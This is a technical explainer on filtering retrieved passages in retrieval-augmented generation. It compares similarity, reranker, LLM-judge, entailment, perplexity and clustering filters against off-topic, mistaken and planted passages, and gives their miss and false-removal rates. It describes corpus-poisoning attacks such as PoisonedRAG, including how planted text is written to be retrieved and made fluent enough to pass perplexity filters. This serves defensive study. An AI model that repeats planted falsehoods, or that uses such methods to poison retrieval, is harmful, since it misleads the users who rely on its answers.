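# Filtering retrieved passages as a defence against bad context: choosing the score, setting the threshold and counting the errors

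## What a passage filter does and the two kinds of mistake it makes

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that the system fetches from a collection when the question is asked. This gives the model newer or more specialised text than it learned from in training, and tends to reduce the number of answers it makes up. But the answer then depends on what the search returns, and the model may repeat a passage that is off the subject, wrong, or written by someone who wants the system to give a false answer. A passage filter is one defence. It scores each fetched passage and drops those on the wrong side of a threshold before the model reads them. The filter can keep a bad passage or drop a good one, and reducing one of these errors usually increases the other.

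### From question to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, which has a collection of passages, a retriever and a language model. An encoder, a neural network, turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an encoder (sometimes the same one) does this for the question. The retriever compares the question's embedding with each passage's, usually by dot product or cosine similarity, and returns the *k* passages with the highest values, called the "top-*k*". Experiments often set *k* to five. The system then puts those passages in a prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer.

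*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) writes retrieval-augmented generation as *ŷ = G(q, R(q, D))*, where *R* picks passages from the collection *D* for the query *q*, and the model *G* produces the answer *ŷ*. A filter *F* adds a step between retrieval and generation, giving *ŷ = G(q, F(q, R(q, D)))*. This step is useful because *R* ranks passages by similarity to the query, and a false passage can be as similar to the query as a true one.

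In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) list other defences, including some that clean the collection before any question arrives, some that change the ranking, and some that inspect the model's internal activations after it has answered. The filters they test sit between retrieval and answering, and in their general scheme a filter may pass a passage, block it or escalate it for someone to judge. Such a filter works only on what the retriever fetched, so it cannot supply a good passage that the retriever missed. If all five passages are bad, a perfect filter leaves the model with an empty context.

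### Four kinds of bad context

Off-topic passages have nothing to do with the question, such as a page about the airspeed of birds when someone has asked about a soap opera. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) studied them in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* by giving a model the top search result for another question in the same dataset.

A passage can also be on topic without containing the answer. Yoran and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?" Their model, Llama-2-13B, correctly named Steve Burton when it had no passages. Search then returned a page about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett, and the model answered incorrectly when given that page.

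Other passages contain honest mistakes. *ACoRN* (2025), which studies the compression of retrieved text, separates out "factual error documents", which are on topic but give an incorrect historical fact or an inaccurate number. Some of Hwang and colleagues' artificial sources contain a typical example, dating the return of the television series *Shameless* for its eighth season to November 2018 instead of November 2017. A fan site could easily make the same mistake in good faith.

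Planted passages are text that someone has put where the system will find it, to steer an answer. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain recounts how an article on a little-visited personal website did this. The article described a made-up hot-dog-eating contest among technology reporters in South Dakota and ranked Germain first, and within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a larger trial, with three posts on each of ten made-up topics and a week of daily queries to ten AI search services. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited one of the posts. The rate would probably be lower for a real subject, because the planted posts would have to compete with genuine pages.

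Researchers who test filters seldom use the open web. Their standard attack is PoisonedRAG, from the paper by Zou and colleagues. The attacker chooses a target question and a false answer, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and adds five short passages to the collection. Each passage must be similar enough to the question for the retriever to return it, and must lead a model that reads it alone to the false answer. Zou and colleagues did this for each target question on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, with 2,681,468 clean passages in the collection. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions. They measured this attack success rate on PaLM 2, a model now several generations old.

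Most published classifications have three categories rather than four because they group mistaken text with planted text. *NOVA* (2026) separates irrelevant passages, relevant ones that lack the answer, and "counterfactual" ones that support a wrong answer. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same division, and cites work by Fang and colleagues which found the two on-topic kinds more misleading than unrelated text. Grouping mistaken and planted text makes sense for the model that reads the passage, since an honest error and a lie can be the same sentence. The difference matters for a filter because attackers tend to leave traces that some filters check for, such as several near-identical passages or wording fitted closely to one question. A single page that gives the wrong year by mistake has no such traces.

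Retrieval can return bad context even without an attacker. *ARMOR* (2026) took the top three passages for questions from three multi-step reasoning benchmarks and classified each passage as supporting the answer, related but inessential, or irrelevant. On every benchmark, a significant fraction of the passages fell into the last two groups.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A filter computes a score *s(x)* for each passage *x* and compares it with a threshold *τ*. Filters differ greatly in what the score measures, and also in whether they remove passages that score above *τ* or below it.

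Yoran and colleagues used a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Their score is the probability that the question and its draft answer follow from the retrieved text. If the score is below 0.5, the system discards that text and uses the answer the language model gives without retrieval. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would discard more text.

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) tests a filter that rejects passages with *high* scores instead of low ones. The score is the share of the question's terms that a passage repeats, on the theory that planted text copies the question. On a collection of scientific abstracts, with planted passages that used only four of the question's terms, the filter let the target through in 5.3% of cases at a threshold of 0.40 and in 78.0% at 0.95. Raising the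 threshold on this filter gives much less protection, so in this report a *stricter setting* means one that removes more passages, whether the threshold is higher or lower.

Three quantities describe how well a filter does at a given setting:

- The **miss rate** is the number of bad passages it keeps, divided by all the bad passages it scored.
- The **false-removal rate** is the number of honest passages it removes, divided by all the honest passages it scored. The security literature calls this the false-positive rate.
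- **Coverage** is the number of relevant passages that survive, divided by all the relevant passages that went in.

What counts as bad depends on what the filter is for. If it targets planted text, only planted passages are bad, and all others count as honest, even if they are off-topic or mistaken. The false-removal rate treats all honest passages alike, so coverage needs its own figure. Suppose the retriever returns one planted passage and nine honest ones, and three of the honest passages are relevant to the question. A filter that removes those three has a false-removal rate of 33% and a coverage of zero. If it removed three off-topic passages instead, the false-removal rate would still be 33%, but coverage would be 100%.

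If each passage's score stays the same, a stricter threshold removes every passage that a looser one removes, and possibly more. Tightening the threshold therefore never raises the miss rate and never lowers the false-removal rate. Removing every passage brings the miss rate to zero, and removing none does the same for the false-removal rate. Working filters can come close to either extreme. On a collection of financial documents, Kumar and Sahaym tested the first stage of TrustRAG, a published defence that clusters similar passages and removes suspicious clusters. That stage missed only 0.9% of planted passages but removed 66.5% of honest ones. On the same collection, a filter based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a small language model, removed only 0.5% of honest passages but missed every planted one.

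### Why passage errors do not settle the answer

Users see one of four outcomes: a correct answer, a misinformation-driven error (a wrong answer that the model took from a false passage), an invented answer that no passage supports, or an abstention, where the system says that it does not know.

Hwang and colleagues counted all four for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,600 trivia questions, according to the kind of passage the model had received. These are the results with no filtering:

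| Outcome | Factual passages | False passages | Irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.4% | 5.1% | 26.1% |
| Misinformation-driven error | – | 75.8% | – |
| Other invented answer | 8.0% | 10.1% | 22.9% |
| Abstention | 0.3% | 4.8% | 50.9% |

The first two columns add up to about 105% and 96%, so the figures are best read as approximate. Even so, every column has more than one outcome. About one answer in twenty was right even though the passages were false, presumably because the model relied on its own memory. When all the passages were factual, the model still made something up about 8% of the time.

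A control experiment by Zou and colleagues shows how much a filter's miss rate can differ from the harm done to the answers. They planted text that consisted only of the target question. The retriever returned it every time, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions. A filter that let all of this text through would have a miss rate of 100%, but those misses would have done almost no harm.

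Planted passages that do argue for something also differ in their effect. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report retrieval separately from answers, using an F1 score that reaches 1 when the retrieved set is exactly the planted set. Two attacks on Natural Questions had nearly equal retrieval scores, 0.96 for PoisonedRAG and 0.95 for a variant of an attack named CorruptRAG, but their success rates were 62% and 88%. Under PoisonedRAG another 27% of the answers were correct, which leaves 11% that were neither right nor what the attacker wanted. (The 62% is well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues measured for the same attack on the same benchmark. The two groups graded answers differently, by language model in one case and by string matching in the other, and success rates from separate test set-ups are hard to compare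 in general.)

The harm a bad passage does also depends on what else is in the context. When Zhang and colleagues expanded the collection with more texts that contained the correct answer, the retrieval score for PoisonedRAG halved, to 0.48, and its success rate fell from 62% to 11%. The model's prior knowledge can also limit the harm. *URAG* (2026) reports an experiment that added ten random documents to the ten the retriever had chosen. Accuracy held up on a task that the model already did well without retrieval, but dropped sharply for most systems on two others.

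The harm from a mistaken removal varies just as much. Dropping one of four passages that all give the right date does no harm, but if the filter drops the only passage that gives it, the model has to rely on its memory or on whatever bad passages remain, or abstain if the system allows it.

### How many bad passages there are to begin with

The miss rate is a share of the planted passages and the false-removal rate is a share of the honest ones, so neither shows whether most of the passages a filter removes are planted or honest. That also depends on the base rate, the share of planted passages among those the filter scores. Suppose a filter misses 10% of planted passages and removes 5% of honest ones, and it scores two sets of 1,000 passages, one with 20 planted passages and the other with 500.

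| | 20 planted | 500 planted |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, removed | 18 | 450 |
| Planted, kept | 2 | 50 |
| Honest, removed | 49 | 25 |
| Honest, kept | 931 | 475 |
| Honest share of all removals | 73% | 5% |
| Planted share of what survives | 0.2% | 9.5% |

The filter is the same in both columns. With 20 planted passages, it removes 67 passages, nearly three in four of them honest. With 500, almost all the passages it removes are planted, but the context that reaches the model is much worse, because close to one in ten surviving passages is planted.

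If *p* is the planted share, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-removal rate, the share of removed passages that are honest is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*]. A filter removes as many honest passages as planted ones when *p* = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *m*), which is about 5.3% for this filter.

Test collections fall on both sides of that line, depending on whether one counts planted text in the whole collection or among the retrieved passages. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, planted text made up between 1.5% and 2.3% of each collection but between 9% and 75% of the retrieved passages, because attackers write passages to be retrieved. With the original PoisonedRAG texts and a top-5 cut, all five passages were planted for 86 of 100 targeted questions. TrustRAG's filter left the context empty for 84 of the 100, so its high removal rate there came mostly from discarding every passage.

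An attacker targeted all of those questions, but presumably most questions put to a working system are not targets. Suppose one question in a thousand is a target, the retriever returns five passages per question, and all five are planted for the target and none for the others. The filter in the table would then remove four or five planted passages per thousand questions, along with about 250 legitimate ones. A benchmark containing only targeted questions would miss those 250 errors, because they come from the other 999 questions.

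## Scoring a passage against the question or the answer

Most passage filters measure how well a passage fits the question. Some have the language model write a draft answer first, and then check whether the passage supports it. To compare them, take the question behind the *Shameless* example from Hwang and colleagues, "When does season 8 of Shameless come back?", and suppose the retriever returns three passages (the wording is illustrative):

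- **Off-topic:** "The peregrine falcon reaches its top speed in a dive."
- **True:** "Season 8 of Shameless came back in November 2017."
- **False:** "Season 8 of Shameless came back in November 2018."

All the scores below give a reason to remove the passage about the falcon, but none gives a reason to remove the false passage and keep the true one unless the right answer is already available from another source.

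### Embedding similarity

The cheapest score is the one that the retriever has already computed. If **q** and **p** are the embeddings of the question and the passage, their cosine similarity is

cos(**q**, **p**) = (**q** · **p**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖),

the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. This is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, so it runs from −1 to 1. The system can embed the whole collection in advance, which leaves one run of the encoder per question and a little arithmetic per passage. A filter that reuses this number costs almost nothing, but it also adds little. It can only remove passages from the bottom of the retriever's own ranking, so it amounts to a top-*k* cut in which *k* varies from question to question.

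A cosine of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the passage is relevant. The developers of BGE, a family of open embedding models, warn on Hugging Face that its similarities fall roughly between 0.6 and 1, so a value above 0.5 does not show that two sentences are similar. In the Hugging Face thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user lists a cosine of 0.75 between a sentence about company profits and one about a painting, and 0.82 between the nonsense word "ajkshdk" and the word "here". The person who replied says, as the BGE developers do, that only the order of the scores matters. Anyone who needs a threshold has to choose it from the similarities the model gives on their own data.

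In the example, the falcon passage should score lowest, though perhaps still above 0.6. The other two passages differ by one digit, so their embeddings probably point in almost the same direction. Suppose the angle between them is 5°, and the true passage lies 30° from the question. The false passage must then lie between 25° and 35° from the question, so its cosine is between 0.82 and 0.91, compared with 0.87 for the true one. It could score slightly higher or lower than the true passage, depending on how the encoder represents the two years.

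### Rerankers

An embedding model processes the question and the passage separately. A reranker, also called a cross-encoder, takes both as a single input and outputs one score, so it can compare individual words in the question with individual words in the passage. The system cannot compute these scores in advance, because the reranker must run on each question and passage together. The usual advice, repeated in Hugging Face's *bge base en*, is therefore to rerank only the top results of an embedding search.

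Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built an early filter of this type. They fine-tuned T5-large, a model with 0.77 billion parameters, on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. For training, they labelled passages from the Wikipedia article on the question's subject as 1 and other retrieved passages as −1. The fine-tuned model gives each passage a score from −1 to 1. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system cuts the retrieved text into pieces of a few sentences, drops those that score below −0.5 and uses the rest. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines retrieved text with text from the web. Yan and colleagues estimated that these steps raised the time per question from 0.36 to 0.51 seconds, excluding retrieval and data processing.

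This training does not tie a score of 0.6 to any particular probability of relevance. Yan and colleagues set the thresholds by trial. The upper threshold was 0.59 for PopQA, 0.5 for health claims and school science questions, and 0.95 for writing biographies, so a passage that scores 0.6 counts as good evidence on PopQA but as doubtful evidence for a biography. The lower threshold on PopQA was −0.99, almost the bottom of the scale, which suggests that many irrelevant passages score very close to −1.

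Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, examined what affects the evaluator's scores using SHAP, which estimates how much each piece of the input raises or lowers a score. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" and Feilden's Wikipedia article, "Henry" raised the score by 0.150 and "occupation" by 0.109. When the passage was about mitochondria instead, "Henry" lowered the score by 0.280. A correct passage about who directed *Titanic* scored low, with the first part of the title lowering the score by 0.459. Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator mostly checks whether names match, and does this badly for types of name that were rare in its training data.

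That analysis covers only nine cases, but the larger tests are consistent with it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that seldom name a person, the evaluator placed 88.3% of questions in the ambiguous middle group. A high score also did not guarantee that the passage held the answer. For the 40 PopQA questions about someone's religion, the evaluator most often judged the retrieval to be good, but the system answered only 5% of them correctly. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages may have been on topic without naming the religion.

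A score based on matching names would separate the passage about the falcon from those about *Shameless*, but it would not separate the true *Shameless* passage from the false one, because both contain the same title and season number. If the evaluator handles television titles as badly as it handled *Titanic*, it might reject both passages about *Shameless*.

### Asking a language model for a grade

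A filter can also prompt a general language model to judge whether a passage contains what is needed to answer the question. Yan and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, which judged the retrieved text correctly between 58% and 65% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 84% for their own evaluator. But they had trained their evaluator on PopQA questions, and ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, so we can infer little from the comparison about how well current models would do.

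Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, instead trained the answering model to grade passages as it writes. They added special markers to its vocabulary, including a pair for "relevant" and "irrelevant", three levels for how far a passage supports the text just written, and a five-point scale for usefulness. GPT-4 labelled some thousands of examples of each type, a second model learned to imitate those labels, and its labels went into the answering model's training text. The relevance score is

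*s*<sub>rel</sub> = P("relevant") / [P("relevant") + P("irrelevant")],

where P is the probability that the model writes that marker next. The system writes one candidate continuation from each passage. It ranks the candidates by the probability of the text plus a weighted sum of the relevance, support and usefulness scores.

The relevance score is a probability in the narrow sense that it lies between 0 and 1 and describes the model's next word. But the model learned to reproduce labels that came indirectly from GPT-4, so at best the score estimates the probability that GPT-4 would have called the passage relevant. The weighted sum can exceed 1, so it is not a probability.

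Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAIN-RAG*, dropped the training and used three prompted language models, which they call agents. The first writes a draft answer from each passage separately. The second, the judge, receives the passage, the question and that draft, and answers "Yes" or "No". The passage's score is

*s* = log P("Yes") − log P("No").

The third agent answers the question from the passages that score at least the average for that question, with the highest-scoring first. Each passage requires one draft and one judgement, so with twenty passages, the most that Chang and colleagues retrieved, the system makes 41 model calls including the final answer, compared with one for plain retrieval-augmented generation.

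Because *s* is a difference of logarithms, e<sup>*s*</sup> gives the odds that the judge writes "Yes" rather than "No". These odds can be implausibly high. For the question "In which US state is New Haven?", the average score was 16.13, or odds of about ten million to one, yet the passages kept included one about a New Haven in Vermont. The final answer, Connecticut, was still correct. When asked for the occupation of Andreas Rüdiger, a German philosopher, the system kept text about both him and the footballer Antonio Rüdiger, and answered that Andreas was a footballer.

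The judge's instructions set two conditions for a "Yes": the passage must provide specific information for answering the question, and the draft must answer the question directly from the passage. The false *Shameless* passage meets both, because it gives a date and the first agent will probably repeat it. The instructions warn that passages may contain factual errors, but neither condition requires the passage to be true. A judge that remembers the broadcast date might still answer "No", but relying on the model's memory is little help on questions where the system retrieves text because that memory is not good enough. Hwang and colleagues make this objection to defences that judge credibility from a model's own knowledge.

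In *To Isolate or to Score?*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) tested a similar design on five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with three agents scoring each passage from 0 to 5. On questions with contradictory documents, 80.8% of the scores from Mistral-7B were 0 or 5, so moving a threshold from 1 to 4 would have changed the decision on at most a fifth of the scores. Asking the model to write out its reasoning first cut the share of extreme scores to 3.5%.

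However, written reasoning does not necessarily determine the score. Lee and colleagues shuffled the steps of the reasoning, then contradicted them, then substituted reasoning about an unrelated question and passage. If the scores depended on the reasoning, they should have moved further from the originals at each stage. For Qwen3-8B on the contradictory documents, the correlation with the original scores was 0.39 after shuffling, 0.04 after contradiction and 0.14 with unrelated reasoning. On those documents, the correlation did not fall steadily for three of the five models.

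Their results also make it harder to attribute a system's gains to its grades. Llama-3.1-8B answered 13.9% of the contradictory-document questions correctly when it read all the passages together. It answered 50.2% correctly when it read each passage separately and grades were used to choose among the answers, but 50.6% with randomly chosen passages and no grades. For Llama, the improvement came from reading one passage at a time. The grades did help Mistral-7B, which scored 43.5% with them and 24.5% with random selection. Larger and newer models may well grade better, but it would be worth comparing their grades with random selection too, because the number of calls grows with the number of agents, passages and rounds of discussion.

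### Checking a passage against a draft answer

Like MAIN-RAG's judge, entailment filters such as the one Yoran and colleagues built need a draft answer, but they replace the large judge with a much smaller natural language inference model. Yoran and colleagues' model had 407 million parameters, while the model that answered the questions had 13 billion. The smaller model labels each passage as supporting the question and its draft answer, contradicting them, or doing neither.

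The main extra work is generating a second answer without the passage, which the system uses as a fallback. For a question that takes several steps, the inference model also checks each intermediate question and answer, and a single failure triggers the fallback. Yoran and colleagues found this too strict because it also discarded relevant passages.

The inference model learned from a general collection of sentence pairs, so an entailment probability of 0.5 may not mean an even chance of entailment when the texts are a search result and an answer to a trivia question. Even a perfectly accurate probability would only be the chance that the passage supports the answer, and a passage can support a false answer.

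What the score does to each *Shameless* passage depends on the draft:

| Draft answer | Falcon passage | Passage with 2017 | Passage with 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | No support | Supports | Contradicts |
| November 2018 | No support | Contradicts | Supports |

If the model writes its draft after reading the false passage, it will probably write "November 2018", and the passage will pass the check. The draft could instead come from the model's memory, as "Steve Burton" did in the *General Hospital* example. The false passage would then fail the check if the model remembers the right date. But if the model wrongly remembers November 2018, the check removes the true passage and keeps the false one.

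### RA-RAG's answer filter

Hwang and colleagues use a related check in Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG), a system that groups passages by source, such as a website or a social media account, and gets a separate answer from each. The check uses AlignScore, a model that measures whether a piece of text is factually consistent with a given context. For each source, it works as follows:

1. The language model answers the question from that source's passages, with instructions to say "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant.
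2. A small model turns the question and answer into a statement. "November 2018" on its own makes no claim that AlignScore could check, so it becomes something like "Season 8 of Shameless came back in November 2018."
3. AlignScore compares the statement with the source's passages.
4. If the score is below the threshold *τ*, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know". Otherwise the answer stands.

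In symbols, with *ŷ* for the answer, *ŷ*\* for the statement, *R*(*q*, *S*) for the passages retrieved from source *S*, and *E* for AlignScore,

*f*(*ŷ*) = "I don't know" if *E*(*ŷ*\*, *R*(*q*, *S*)) < *τ*, and *ŷ* otherwise.

Hwang and colleagues set *τ* to 0.1, which earlier work had found best for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. If AlignScore were the probability that a passage supports a statement, this threshold would accept answers with a 90% chance of having no support. The value is therefore better treated as a setting that worked on one kind of text.

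The rule removes answers and never removes a passage. It also tests whether an answer has support in the passages, which is different from whether the answer is true. Suppose the only passage from a source is the one about the falcon, and the model answers "November 2017" from memory. The answer is right, but nothing in the passage supports it, so the rule replaces it with "I don't know". If the source supplies the false passage and the model answers "November 2018", the statement matches the passage almost word for word and the answer stands. (In Hwang and colleagues' tests, most misinformation-driven errors survived the filter.)

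RA-RAG discards even a right answer if the model supplied it from memory rather than from the source's passages. It rates each source by how often its answers agree with a weighted vote across all the sources, leaving out every "I don't know". If it counted answers from memory, an unreliable source with few relevant passages could earn a good rating from facts that it never published.

Those ratings decided the result for the actual *Shameless* question. Of six sources, three ended with "I don't know", two with November 2018 and one with November 2017. Hwang and colleagues also ran a plain majority vote after the AlignScore filter, and it chose 2018. RA-RAG chose 2017 because it had rated the source with that answer at 0.89 and the two that answered 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32. The false answers had passed the support check, so RA-RAG rejected them only because of their sources' records on other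 questions.

Answering separately from every source in a large collection would take many calls to the language model, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down, stopping once it has answers other than "I don't know" from four sources. With 1,000 sources, this took an average of 8.66 calls per question.

### Scoring by the effect on the right answer

An older method, FILCO, does use the right answer, but only during training. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split passages into sentences and looked for the one that would help most. They tried three measures. One checks whether the sentence contains the right answer, and another counts the words that it shares with the answer or, for checking claims, with the claim. The third measures how much the sentence changes the probability that the model gives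 the right answer:

*f*(*t*) = P(*o* | *t*, *q*) / P(*o* | *q*),

where *t* is the sentence, *q* the question and *o* the right answer. This ratio can be any positive number, and a value above 1 means that the sentence makes the right answer more likely. It takes one run of the model for each sentence and one more for the question alone.

Suppose the model gives "November 2017" a probability of 0.2 without any passage, 0.9 with the true passage and 0.02 with the false one. The ratio is 4.5 for the true passage and 0.1 for the false one, and it should be near 1 for the falcon passage. The ratio separates the true passage from the false one because the calculation already includes the correct date.

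A system in use does not have the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues used these measures only to choose sentences for questions with known answers. They then trained a second model to pick out the same sentences from the question and the passages alone. On Wikipedia passages, across six tasks, this filtering shortened the prompts by 44% to 64%. On Natural Questions, it raised the share of exactly correct answers by 4.3 percentage points with one answering model and 8.6 with another, compared with giving the model the full passage.

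These gains come from removing distracting text, since nobody had planted false passages in the collection. Wang and colleagues warn that, in claim checking, choosing sentences that share many words with a false claim may reinforce the error. The trained filter has a similar weakness on the *Shameless* question. It was trained to recognise sentences that answer a question, and the sentence with November 2018 looks as much like an answer as the one with November 2017.

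## Scoring a passage against trusted text or against the other passages

A filter that compares passages with the question or a draft answer has trouble telling the two *Shameless* dates apart. Other filters compare each passage with a trusted corpus (text the defender believes is clean) or with the other passages. Most check for traces that attackers tend to leave, so they can catch some planted passages without being given the right answer, but they catch few honest mistakes.

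### Position in embedding space

One such score is the distance between a passage and the centre of the trusted corpus. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, defines it as

*d*(*x*) = 1 − cos(**e**<sub>*x*</sub>, **ē**),

where **e**<sub>*x*</sub> is the passage's embedding and **ē** is the average embedding of the corpus. A high score means that the passage's subject or style is unusual for the corpus. In a collection of television reviews, the passage about the falcon would probably score high. The two passages about *Shameless* would get nearly the same score in any collection.

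This distance treats every direction in embedding space alike, although text varies much more along some directions than others. Another score, Directional Relative Shifts (DRS), concentrates on the directions in which clean text hardly varies. To compute a score of this kind, the defender finds those directions from the trusted embeddings, then divides the passage's deviation along each one by the standard deviation of the trusted text:

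shift = |**v** · (**e**<sub>*x*</sub> − **ē**)| / *σ*<sub>**v**</sub>,

where **v** is a direction of length 1. Suppose the trusted text has a standard deviation of 0.10 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A deviation of 0.05 is ordinary along the first, at half a standard deviation, but along the second it is five standard deviations.

The score needs a large trusted corpus. With 500 trusted texts and embeddings of 768 numbers, at least 269 directions have a measured variance of exactly zero because there are too few texts. Even with plenty of text, "consistent with the corpus" only means that the passage has a typical position in embedding space, and a passage that gives the wrong year can have a typical position too.

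How far planted text stands out also depends on the corpus. Thornton compared 96,561 Wikipedia articles with 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. The planted texts gave instructions for tasks such as bypassing a login or extracting data. Words like "bypass" and "exfiltration" are rare in Wikipedia, so a score based on rare words can pick out the planted texts there, but these words are common on a security site. Detection difficulty differed between the two collections by a factor of 13 to 62. Thornton calls this result exploratory, and the first comparison used only nine attacks per collection. Still, it is a good reason not to reuse an anomaly threshold from Wikipedia on a company's technical documents.

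Thornton found a steadier signal in query logs by comparing how often the system retrieves a document for sensitive questions and for harmless ones. This comparison doesn't depend on the document's vocabulary, but a newly planted document has no retrieval history to compare.

### Perplexity

The perplexity of a text of *n* words is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(*w*<sub>*i*</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub> … *w*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)),

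where P is the probability that a language model gives each word after reading the words before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words. Here "consistent" means fluent by the standards of the model that does the scoring, usually a small one such as GPT-2. Thornton gives typical values of 20 to 40 for web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation, so a threshold of 45 that works on web pages would remove most of a technical manual.

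Whether perplexity catches planted text depends on how the attacker wrote it. Some attacks use HotFlip, which swaps words in a text until its embedding is close to the question's and tends to leave nonsensical strings of words. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, found that a perplexity filter removed at least 99.6% of the planted texts from two such attacks. The same filter removed only 21% to 62% of the texts from a third attack, which was designed to keep the text fluent as well as similar to the question. This difference between attacks probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, report that the perplexities of clean and planted text overlap considerably, and the perplexity filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested on financial documents missed every planted passage.

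Averaging perplexity over a whole text can also hide a short stretch of nonsense. For example, a planted text might start with 20 jumbled words at a perplexity of 400 and continue with 80 fluent words at a perplexity of 20. The whole text then has a perplexity of about 36, which is normal for the web. If the filter scores each half separately, the first half has a perplexity of about 66 and the second has a perplexity of 20.

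Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter named RAGuard on this idea. It splits each passage into two chunks and computes *f*, the logarithm of perplexity, for each. It then applies two tests:

- The difference, *f*(first) − *f*(second), must not be unusually high or unusually low.
- The larger of the two values must not be unusually high.

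To decide which values are unusual, RAGuard computes the same quantities for 1,000 random texts from the collection. A passage fails if its difference falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of the sample, or if its larger value falls in the top 2.5%. The test on the difference alone therefore removes about 5% of passages that resemble the sample.

On Natural Questions, under the PoisonedRAG attack, RAGuard missed 3.8% of planted passages and removed 2.8% of clean ones. A filter using the perplexity of the whole passage missed 40.7% of planted passages and removed 69.7% of clean ones. RAGuard also has a third test, based on similarity to the question, so not all of this improvement comes from the split.

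The sample comes from the collection that the attacker may have altered. This hardly matters for Natural Questions, where the sample would contain an average of 0.2 planted texts if 500 of the 2.7 million texts were planted. It could matter in a small collection. If 2% of the texts were planted, as in some of Kumar and Sahaym's collections, the sample would contain about 20 of them. The top 2.5% of the sample is only 25 texts, so planted texts could fill most of it and raise the cut-off to their scores.

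GMTP, a method from Kim, Kim and colleagues, tests individual words instead. It finds the words that contribute most to the passage's similarity to the question, hides them one at a time, and uses BERT, a small language model, to estimate the probability of each hidden word from the text around it. The score is the average of the five lowest probabilities, and the filter removes passages that score below a tenth of the average for 1,000 clean, relevant documents. GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the planted texts from all three attacks, including the fluent one. But when nothing was planted, it lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 23% to 33% on MS MARCO, another set of real search queries.

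All three of those attacks add words to a passage to make the system retrieve it. The sentence "Season 8 of Shameless came back in November 2018" contains no such words, and a language model should give 2018 about the same probability as 2017, so the sentence would probably pass every fluency test.

If a trusted corpus contains the answer, the system could use an inference model to check whether a passage contradicts the corpus. But it could also answer from the corpus directly, and would then gain little from the passage.

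### Clusters of similar passages

The passages that an attacker plants for one question tend to resemble one another. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between planted passages on MS MARCO and 0.309 between clean ones. Three filters treat high similarity between passages as a sign that they were planted.

The first stage of TrustRAG divides the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means, an algorithm that groups texts with nearby embeddings. It then checks how many words the passages in a group share in the same order, and removes a tight group with high overlap. The overlap check is meant to protect honest passages that happen to share a group with a single planted one.

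K-means always produces two groups, even if no passage was planted, so the overlap check has to prevent needless removals, and it does not always succeed. When Cheng and colleagues ran TrustRAG with nothing planted, it removed 20.5% to 47.2% of the passages, depending on the dataset.

RAGDefender, from Kim, Lee and Koo, first estimates how many passages are planted and then chooses which ones to remove. For questions that one passage can answer, it works as follows:

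1. It divides the passages into two clusters.
2. It picks the five most important terms across the passages, and counts the passages that contain at least three of them.
3. If more than half of the passages do, it takes the size of the larger cluster as the number planted. Otherwise, it takes the size of the smaller one.
4. It ranks the passages by how often they appear among the most similar pairs, and removes that number from the top.

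Neither cluster can be empty, so this version always removes at least one passage, even when none are planted. In one test on Natural Questions, with 20 planted passages and 5 honest ones, RAGDefender estimated an average of 21.4 planted passages and detected 94% of the 20. If it removed as many passages as it estimated, about 19 were planted and 2 or 3 were honest, around half of the honest passages.

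For questions that need several passages, RAGDefender counts the passages whose similarity to the others is above both the mean and the median. The genuine passages for such a question cover different subjects, so they should be less alike than the planted ones.

*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches the whole collection for planted documents before any question arrives. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbours, then keeps only the links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If three or more documents are all linked to one another, it removes them. On average, it removed just under 2% of honest documents and missed 5.7% of those planted by the simpler version of PoisonedRAG, which does not need access to the retriever.

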